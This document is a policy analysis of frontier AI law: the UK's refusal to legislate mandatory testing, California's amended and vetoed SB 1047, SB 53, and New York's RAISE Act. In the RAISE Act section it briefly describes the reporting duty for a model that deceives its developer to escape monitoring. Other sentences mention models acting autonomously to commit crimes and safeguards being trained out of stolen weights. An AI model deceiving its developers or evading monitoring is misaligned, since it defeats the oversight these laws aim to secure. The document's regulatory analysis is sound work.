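The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

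The resulting report, *Guardrails for growth*, appeared on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. The table lists the ten gaps and the reason voluntary testing does not fill each of them.

| Gap in the UK's framework | Why voluntary testing does not fill it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | The institute can measure a risk, but no law establishes how much is too much |
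| No legal power to get access to models | A developer can refuse |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A developer can choose which claims outsiders may check |
| Too little control over training, containment and use inside the company | Tests shortly before release may come too late |
| No proof of safety required before release | A developer can release a model without any |
| No mandatory incident reporting | The institute may never hear of an accident |
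| No power to restrict or halt a model | The institute can only warn |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible releases | Nobody can recall a model that users have already downloaded |
| Inadequate liability and redress | A test does not compensate a victim |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Testers may need information that only employees have |

As Smith describes it, the October amendment could partly fill the gaps on access, verification and incident reporting, but only for companies that supply essential services. It would not be the general law on frontier models that Labour promised in 2024.

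The committee also argued, as the European Commission had in 2021, that safeguards would help the economy because people would use AI more if they trusted it. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to annual output each year, leaving the economy up to £400 billion larger after a decade. Those estimates don't measure how much of the gain depends on regulation. The committee's other economic argument was that Britain could export its expertise in testing AI. This argument is more specific, and a country without its own leading developers could plausibly export such expertise.

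### Reynolds's argument and Byrne's reply

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's clearest reason for not legislating. He told the BBC that making AI safe was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China. If a legal step made Britain lose access to them, he said, "That would be counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

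Reynolds applied this to testing. He opposed a legal duty to carry out independent tests before release, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). His own party's government had planned much the same duty two years earlier. The table shows how Labour's commitment changed.

| Date | Labour's position on frontier AI law | Change from the row above |
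|---|---|---|
| June 2024, manifesto | Binding regulation of the few companies building the most powerful models | |
| July 2024, King's Speech | Seek to establish legislation placing requirements on those developers | Weakened |
| June 2025 | A wider bill, at least a year later | Postponed |
| May 2026, King's Speech | No AI bill | Removed |
| October 2026 | Legislate "wherever necessary", with an amendment on essential services | Strengthened |
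| December 2026 | No legal duty of independent testing before release | Testing duty removed |

Competitiveness is a documented reason for the December refusal, because Reynolds, a cabinet minister, said he opposed the duty out of worry that foreign companies would keep their products out of Britain. It would be a mistake to assume that the same worry explains the delays of 2025, because the reports from that year were about Washington and Britain's appeal to investors.

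Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, since the EU has rules for American developers. The committee had accepted that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, but that limits Britain's control over how they build models more than over what they sell to British customers. So Reynolds was wrong to say that no one country could pass such a law, if he meant that Parliament lacks the power.

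His fear that developers would withhold their models from Britain is harder to answer, because Parliament can't make a company sell there. Whether a developer would leave depends on what the law requires. Data protection law seems to have caused most of the past delays to British releases, so those delays are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a testing duty. The EU's code of practice is a better comparison, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accepted its terms on outside evaluation and still sell in Europe. Britain is a smaller market, but a law that accepted the same evaluations would add little to their costs.

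Ministers have not been consistent about the risk of losing access either. They proposed the October amendment even though, according to Smith, it would let them require tests from foreign developers, so the risk did not lead them to reject every binding rule. They may have thought developers would tolerate a power limited to essential services, or that cybersecurity was worth the risk.

### Whether voluntary access now stands in the way of a law

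Britain has kept substantial access to new AI models without a statute. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, who in October were evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models. Constantin reports that the institute also found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. Few governments could have discovered that on their own, and a poorly designed law could put that access at risk.

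But this access is still not guaranteed. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before release. Ministers would not have needed to do this if they could count on keeping it. A British statute could require a company to hand over an unreleased model, but it could not make Washington allow the handover. Reynolds's argument is more persuasive for pre-release access than for ordinary commercial sales.

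Officials fear that the institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. This suggests that voluntary testing now makes compulsory testing harder to introduce. As the institute learns more from developers' cooperation, ministers have more to lose by legislating and can more easily say that the present system works. This can happen without any threat from developers. The officials' fear explains the government's caution better than it predicts what developers would do, because it is weaker evidence than a company's stated refusal would be.

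The fear that companies would stop cooperating if Parliament created a regulator is also an argument for a law, because they could also stop for commercial reasons or because they disliked a test result. Only days before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. A law could leave voluntary testing in place and apply only when a developer refused access, which would protect the current arrangement better than a general licensing system. It would still carry some risk, because a developer unwilling to share its model could choose not to release it in Britain.

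## How California's SB 1047 was amended and then vetoed

Unlike the British bill, SB 1047 was published, and lawmakers revised it repeatedly between February and August 2024. Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, gave up several of the stricter clauses, some at Anthropic's request, while other lawmakers added new duties. Both houses passed the final bill by wide margins, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

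### The bill Wiener introduced

The February version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and models likely to perform about as well, even if trained with less computing power. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so the bill was aimed at future models.

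Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". This meant the ability to help cause mass casualties, for example with a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks or crimes committed by the model itself. A developer that could rule this out had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the other duties.

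A developer that couldn't rule out hazardous capabilities in a model would have to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not train or release the model. A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would issue standards and review yearly certificates. A version of the bill from later that spring extended the perjury penalty to those certificates.

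### What changed by August

The first big revision in the Assembly made the bill stricter. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the exemption for models that a developer had judged safe. The business lobby CalChamber had complained that developers could not make that judgement before training, because the model did not yet exist to test. The committee agreed, but it responded by applying the duties to every covered model. It also required outside audits and created a Board of Frontier Models to supervise the new division.

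Most of the concessions came on 15 August, in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The table compares the February bill with the version sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model.

| Provision | February 2024 | August 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
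| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP, or of similar ability | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs; fine-tuned models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million | Weakened |
| Safety plan | Only if the developer could not rule out hazardous capabilities | For every covered model, with a redacted copy made public | Strengthened |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Weakened |
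| Training a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Developer must refrain | No express ban | Removed |
| Releasing such a model | Developer must refrain | Banned | Strengthened |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required, with unclear reach over other people's copies | Required only for models the developer controls | Weakened |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 | Strengthened |
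| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Kept |
| Perjury penalty for false certificates | Yes | No | Removed |
| Fines for developers | Up to 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30%; no harm needed | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%; only for harm or imminent risk | Weakened |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or an imminent threat | No such limit in the bill | Strengthened |
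| Whistleblowers | Protected when they report breaches | Also protected when they report unreasonable risks | Strengthened |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models | Weakened |

The August bill kept the main safety duties and made some stronger than in February. Developers of the largest models would still have had to write and follow a safety plan, pay for an outside audit and hold back a model that was too dangerous. The amendments weakened enforcement most. Under the February bill, a developer that skipped its safety tests without causing harm could have faced a fine. Under the August bill, the attorney general could only have asked a court to order that developer to comply, unless the breach created an imminent risk.

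The audit rule changed more than the table shows. The June version required an auditor's certificate before each release, starting in 2028. The final version moved the start of audits to 2026 but no longer made a release depend on the auditor's approval.

### Who asked for the concessions

Many of the August changes match those Anthropic (2024) requested in a 23 July letter to the Appropriations Committee's chair, Buffy Wicks. The company refused to support the bill as it stood, but promised its support if lawmakers made all the changes it listed.

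Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047 was that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. It had spent months writing its own safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy had exposed many ambiguities. It expected a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models to do worse. It proposed that developers write and publish their own safety plans, and that the state mostly punish them for having no plan or lying about the one they had. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor plan had contributed to it.

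This approach leaves room for companies to learn, but liability is a weak safeguard against catastrophe because a lawsuit comes too late to prevent mass deaths and few companies could pay the damages.

Anthropic asked Wiener to remove the Frontier Model Division from the bill because it feared the division would have broad and vague powers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also objected to the division's power to change which models the bill covered. According to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Wiener removed the division but moved three of its tasks to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so his account is good evidence of the reasons its supporters gave.

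Both companies wanted the perjury penalty removed. Andreessen Horowitz argued that company officers would have to swear to guesses about risk, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger. Under the amended bill, developers would send the attorney general "statements" instead of sworn certificates, and existing law on false documents would apply.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the focus from the result to the developer's conduct. A developer that tested as thoroughly as its peers but still missed a dangerous ability would have had a better defence under reasonable care. Calvin says the change was made because models can behave unexpectedly and because reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. CalChamber had called the earlier standard impossible to meet before training, and Anthropic had objected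 to letting the state sue to enforce it when no harm had occurred.

The restriction on fines also came from Anthropic's campaign against enforcement before harm occurred. Anthropic would have let the state act against a developer that had no safety plan, but Wiener went further than the company had asked, and the final bill allowed no fine for that alone.

The $100 million threshold was already in the bill by June, and Wiener used it to argue that the bill would not affect start-ups. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning was added in August. Anthropic had suggested $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Wiener chose a flat $10 million, which no agency could have lowered.

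Anthropic also wanted 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, no duty on cloud companies to check who their customers were, and narrower whistleblower protection. But Wiener kept the 72-hour deadline and the customer checks, and narrowed the whistleblower protection only slightly, by letting contractors rely on the developer's internal reporting channel.

Competitiveness arguments had their clearest influence on the fine-tuning threshold. Calvin says the threshold was meant to protect the open-source ecosystem, and Wiener called open-source developers "an important source of innovation" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). These statements come close to documenting that the competitiveness argument about small firms shaped the threshold. Calvin also wrote that the amendments as a whole answered people who wanted to protect California's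 "thriving and competitive AI ecosystem". But he gave more specific reasons for the other changes, such as bureaucracy and premature enforcement, so competitiveness is only a plausible cause of those changes.

### The campaign after the amendments

On 21 August the two best-known AI companies in San Francisco took opposite positions on the bill in letters. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. He still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and that the rules for auditors might bring back the rigid standards Wiener had removed.

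OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, partly because national rules would help the United States keep its advantage over China. It also warned that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to "leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety plans and the Board of Frontier Models only to say that a state should not oversee such matters.

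Anthropic's letter weakens OpenAI's case, because Anthropic was a direct competitor in the same city, would have faced the same duties, and called the burden feasible. Anthropic did stand to gain from the bill, which would have forced its rivals to adopt the kind of safety policy it already had. But OpenAI and Google had similar policies, so this advantage was probably small.

Wiener had already answered the relocation argument in a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that the bill's duties would depend on doing business in California, so a developer could escape them only by giving up business in the world's fifth-largest economy. He added that people had made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law and been wrong.

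Andreessen Horowitz had a good legal reply. It pointed out that the bill contained no clause linking a developer's duties to business in California, and argued that the state could not regulate conduct elsewhere. If courts had agreed, developers might have avoided the bill by leaving the state. The firm's evidence that companies would leave was much weaker. It cited Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters or built large sites in other states years before the bill existed.

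The firm's claim that the bill would burden start-ups also had problems. The firm said that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but it was counting the total computing power used to train each model, and that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The firm also pointed to start-ups that had raised more than $100 million, but the bill's $100 million threshold counted only the cost of computing power for a single model.

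Open-source developers had a stronger complaint, because once a company publishes a model, other people can remove its safeguards and the company can't recall their copies. The June amendment met part of this complaint by limiting the shutdown duty to models the developer controls. Lofgren's letter of 7 August warned that "kill switches" would let a developer disable other people's products (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), but the amendment had already made that warning out of date for published models.

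She also feared that developers would stop publishing models if the law held them responsible for misuse, and this objection was still reasonable. The $10 million threshold protected people who modified a model, but the original developer still had to assess what such modifications could do. The Assembly privacy committee doubted whether a developer could guarantee safety when others could modify its model. OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples could begin to change a model's behaviour, which is far less training than the bill's fine-tuning threshold. Although the final bill required reasonable care instead of a guarantee and excluded harm that the original model had not materially helped to cause, a cautious company might still have decided not to publish.

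Lofgren also warned of a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, citing Meta's decision not to release an advanced model in Europe. OpenAI then quoted her warning in its letter, so the two letters are not independent evidence of that risk. GovAI later found that data protection law was the main regulatory barrier to releases in Europe, which makes the example a poor guide to the effects of a safety bill.

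On 15 August, eight House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* calls this a rare move for members of Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again four days later. They acknowledged "great improvements" but still thought the science too immature for such a law, and warned that America's lead over China was not guaranteed. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned" but "ill-informed". According to KQED, she denied Politico's suggestion that she wanted to hurt Wiener because he might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat.

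Trade associations relied more heavily on competitiveness arguments. SIIA and CTA told Newsom that the bill would undermine innovation, hurt California's economy and weaken national security (*Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024)). The bill's supporters included Elon Musk and a group of former OpenAI employees. The former employees told Newsom and legislative leaders that companies were racing to build systems that could help cause cyberattacks or create biological weapons (*Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024)).

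### The veto message

Newsom's (2024) main stated reason for vetoing the bill was that it selected models by their cost and computing power, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

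Newsom's two complaints call for different changes to the bill. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the state should cover more models, but it should exempt many large models if the danger depends on how they are used. Newsom did not say which change he preferred.

His second complaint also fits this bill poorly. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. But the main duties applied to training and releasing a model, and a developer would not have had to repeat them for each function. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, makes the stronger objection that a state which lets companies build unsafe models cannot enforce limits on what people then do with them. Considering how a system is used matters a great deal for hiring software, where the harm comes from a particular decision, but is less helpful for a model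 that anyone could use to plan a cyberattack.

Newsom rejected some of the opponents' other arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, while OpenAI and Lofgren had argued the opposite. But he insisted that any law rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. With the veto, he announced that several academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, would analyze the risks of leading models, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

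### How much of the veto competitiveness explains

Near the start of his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he later warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". But he did not mention China, companies leaving the state or developers withholding models. Michigan Public (2024) went beyond what he wrote when it reported that he had described the rules as a possible burden on the state's leading companies "as Silicon Valley competes in the global AI race".

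His stated reason did match another argument from the bill's opponents. CalChamber's coalition had complained in June that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". In August, a coalition letter published by NetChoice (2024) said no amendment could fix the problem of regulating "model development instead of misuse". France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument against the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The argument did not depend on any claim about foreign rivals in either case.

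The strictness of SB 1047's duties probably mattered more to Newsom than its size threshold. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which also selects developers by computing power but mostly requires disclosure. SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of care, yearly audits and a ban on releasing dangerous models.

Worry about California's AI industry is one likely reason for Newsom to dislike strict duties. Others are the weak science of AI testing, which he mentioned, and pressure from prominent members of his own party. Competitiveness is therefore a plausible and perhaps important cause of the veto, but the veto message does not show that it was one.

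### Why the concessions did not save the bill

The August amendments addressed objections to particular clauses and at least partly won over Anthropic. Most of the other opponents objected to any state regulation of frontier model development. OpenAI wrote its letter six days after the amendments and did not name a clause whose removal would have satisfied it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto the next day.

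Anthropic partly blamed the bill's supporters for the strength of the opposition, because it thought they had recognised the problem of unnecessary burdens only "very late in the process". An earlier compromise might have kept some critics from organising. But there is little sign in the votes that softening the bill won over legislators. The Senate had passed an earlier version, harsher in some ways, by 32 votes to 1. It passed the final version by 30 to 9, and the Assembly did so by 48 to 16, according to an online encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Senate total was enough to override a veto, but the Assembly's was six votes short of the required two thirds.

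After the veto, Wiener said that companies building a very powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. In 2025, SB 53 brought back some of SB 1047's provisions, including published safety plans and whistleblower protection. In November 2026, the governor's office announced steps towards mandatory standards.

One set of concessions may have made the bill easier to veto. The February version covered models as capable as the largest ones, whatever they had cost to train. Lawmakers dropped that test and added a $100 million minimum training cost, which reassured start-ups. The state could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but lowering the minimum cost would have required a new law. A cheap but dangerous model would therefore have stayed outside the law, which was what Newsom objected to. Keeping the ability test would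 have partly answered him, but it would have made it harder for Wiener to promise small developers that the bill did not apply to them.

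## How disclosure replaced stricter duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would have required them to act safely. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill, in June 2025, but Governor Hochul insisted on rewriting it around California's text. Opponents in both states warned of lost competitiveness, but other reasons for the changes are better documented. California lacked evidence about which safety rules work, and New York wanted rules that matched California's.

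### The expert report behind SB 53

Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the expert review that Newsom had announced with the veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which their working group published on 17 June 2025, took no position on any bill. It argued that developers know more than anyone else about the risks of their models but publish too little of what they know, and compared them with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. If developers had to publish more, lawmakers would have the evidence to write better rules later.

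The working group considered independent assessment essential in addition to disclosure, because a developer can only disclose what it knows. The group's main principles include legal protection for outside evaluators, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting accidents, but they do not expressly include a mandatory annual audit.

Bommasani and colleagues also wanted to protect innovation and spare developers from conflicting state rules. But much of their case for disclosure was that the science of testing AI was immature and lawmakers needed better evidence. This is a documented reason for the shift from duties of care to disclosure. Newsom's veto message had asked for evidence-based rules, and Wiener's office said SB 53 drew on their report. Wiener also needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and one based on the governor's own report was harder to veto.

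### How SB 53 changed between July and September 2025

The Senate passed SB 53 in May, before the report came out. Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans that summer, while the bill was in the Assembly. On 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection voted 9 to 0 to make the bill stricter despite industry objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

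The most important addition was a yearly audit, in which an independent firm would check whether a developer followed its own safety plan. Few firms were qualified, so the committee set the start for 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The committee also changed the definition of a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Developers would have had to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one of the danger thresholds in their own plans.

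The committee narrowed the bill in one respect, by exempting developers with yearly revenue of $100 million or less. It said this was to avoid undue burdens on smaller start-ups, so this clause has a documented link to the competitiveness argument about small firms.

Amendments on 29 August and 5 September removed or weakened much of what the committee had approved. The table compares the July version with the signed law. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

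| Subject | July 2025 | Signed law, September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None | Removed |
| Revenue above which the fullest duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | Weakened |
| Developers with less revenue | No duties | A short report on each new model | Strengthened |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Weakened |
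| Model first crosses a danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable | Removed |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Summaries sent to the state | Weakened |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | The same | Kept |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | Weakened |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees in critical safety roles | Weakened |
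| Updating the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general can change it | A state department can only recommend changes | Weakened |

The reasons for most of these changes are not public. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic provided technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with the trade group TechNet. Wiener's staff told the newspaper they could not say who was behind particular edits or why. Legislative officials later refused to release the correspondence (San Francisco Public Press, 2026).

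Some opponents did make competitiveness arguments. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, wrote that the bill's vague definition of catastrophic risk could push AI development "out of state or abroad", according to the Senate's analysis of the final bill. It added that publishing detailed reports would make it harder for developers to keep a competitive edge. At a hearing on 11 September, Diane Dixon, a Republican legislator, asked how lawmakers could know that they would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that a disaster would provoke a backlash that could damage innovation far more.

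These objections make competitiveness a plausible cause of the September changes, but it explains some changes better than others. A shortage of auditors and immediate cost are both weak explanations for removing the audits. The committee had already addressed the shortage by delaying the requirement until 2030, which also meant that no company would have had to pay for a compulsory audit until more than four years later. Companies may have objected to outside inspection in principle, or feared that other states would copy the clause with an earlier date.

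### What SB 53 requires

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up with $2 billion from investors but little revenue therefore has only the lighter duties, however capable its model. In 2025 the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that the law covered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

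Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that danger, uses outside assessors, and protects its model weights from theft. It must also cover models the company uses only internally. The company sets its own thresholds for danger, and the law doesn't say how safe a model has to be.

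Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its main penalty clause applies only to large ones. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with about 3% under the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

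The duty to follow the framework makes SB 53 more than a disclosure law. If a company promises to have outsiders test a model and then skips the test, the attorney general can seek a fine. But the risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break.

### The RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it

The New York bill also required large developers to publish a safety plan, but it went further than SB 53. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a developer had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before releasing a model and could not release one that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from crimes committed by a model acting largely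 on its own.

Under the bill, the attorney general could have sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction. Combined with the release ban, this would have let the state stop a dangerous model if it persuaded a judge that the risk was unreasonable. Officials could have asked to see a nearly unredacted safety plan.

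The bill also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities. Sources told Lapowsky (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*) that the clause was meant to cover companies such as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had reportedly used this method. The clause would have applied the same rules to a Chinese rival, so its removal fits poorly with the argument about losing the lead to China.

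The original RAISE bill required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but lawmakers removed both provisions before the June vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Some later comparisons overlook this, including Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), which attributes the removal of the audit requirement to the 2026 amendments. The governor cannot have removed it, since it was not in the bill she received.

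### The governor's redraft and the final law

In December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's entire text with SB 53's wording, with few changes. Sources who had seen the proposal described it to Lapowsky and to Axios, which reported it in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. One source told Lapowsky that the message to lawmakers was "Take it or leave it."

Lawmakers won some changes. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on condition that they pass a chapter amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table shows the main provisions in the three versions, ending with the amended law in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The last column compares the amended law with the June bill.

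| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's redraft, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban | Removed |
| Safeguards | Must be "appropriate" | Developer describes its own | Developer describes its own in detail | Weakened |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the redraft | Weakened |
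| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing cost | No special rule | No special rule | Removed |
| Incidents to report | Include events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Only after harm | Mostly after harm | Weakened |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Strengthened |
| Report on each new model | None | Required | Required | Strengthened |
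| State access to the full safety plan | On request | None | No express right | Removed |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |
| Start | 90 days after the bill becomes law | Not reported | 1 January 2027 | Postponed |

The new test for coverage weakened only part of the law. Except under its rule on distillation, the June bill covered a model only if its computing power cost more than $100 million. The amended law has no minimum cost, so as computing gets cheaper it will still cover a wealthy company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP for $60 million. But it places fewer duties than the June bill did on a developer that spends heavily and has little revenue.

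New York's amendments kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but narrowed the duty to report stolen model weights. Under the June bill, a developer had to report a theft if there was demonstrable evidence that it increased the risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, as in California, a theft counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer might therefore have no duty to report a theft until the following year, when it learns that a criminal used the weights to hurt someone. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that whoever fully controls a stolen model can train away its safeguards.

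The New York State Senate text requires developers to report some incidents even if nobody is hurt, so critics go slightly too far when they say that developers must now report only after harm. Developers must report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But they would normally not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, unless it caused damage on a catastrophic scale.

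New York's amended law dropped the ban on dangerous releases and the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction, which was the most direct way to enforce that ban. Its enforcement clause provides only for fines.

### Where New York ended stricter than California

The clearest difference between the two laws is the deadline for reporting incidents. If a developer learns that it has lost control of a model and someone has been injured, it has 72 hours to tell New York but 15 days to tell California. New York's deadline also starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for a long internal investigation. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

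New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can write rules and consider new reporting or publication requirements without going back to the legislature. Cooley notes that California gave its administering agency no similar power.

Large developers must file a statement with the office at least every two years, naming their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, and failing to file can cost them $1,000 a day. This resembles a licence, but under the New York State Senate text, the office can't reject a company because its model is unsafe.

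New York lawmakers also changed some of California's wording. The RAISE Act requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, while SB 53 uses the word "approaches", according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). This should make it harder to comply with a page of general principles, though the developer still chooses its own safeguards.

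California's law protects whistleblowers more strongly, since the RAISE Act has no protection specific to AI companies. The office of Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, told MultiState that New York labour law already covered most of the conduct in the deleted whistleblower clause. California's law also took effect a year earlier.

### The argument for matching rules

Bommasani and colleagues had written that states could try new policies while working towards harmonised rules that would reduce the burden on developers. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Three months later, Hochul said the RAISE Act created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*).

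If state laws differed, companies that train one model for the whole country would have to track different definitions, forms and deadlines in each state, and the burden would grow as more states passed laws. Leading the Future, a political group backed by investors and AI executives, said state laws like the RAISE Act would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership".

Matching rules save some effort, but this does not show the common rules should be weak. New York could have kept California's forms and definitions and added a ban on dangerous releases, and a company following both laws would still have needed only one safety plan. The saving is also small compared with the resources of the few companies with the fullest duties. Conflicting laws would be a stronger objection, but a developer can meet both a 72-hour deadline and a 15-day deadline by reporting within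 72 hours.

Matching rules also reduce the benefit of a second law. The largest developers already had to comply with SB 53, so a near-copy mainly allowed another attorney general to punish the same failures. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the redraft and vetoing the bill, and said that SB 53, which "was always meant to be a floor", would become the ceiling.

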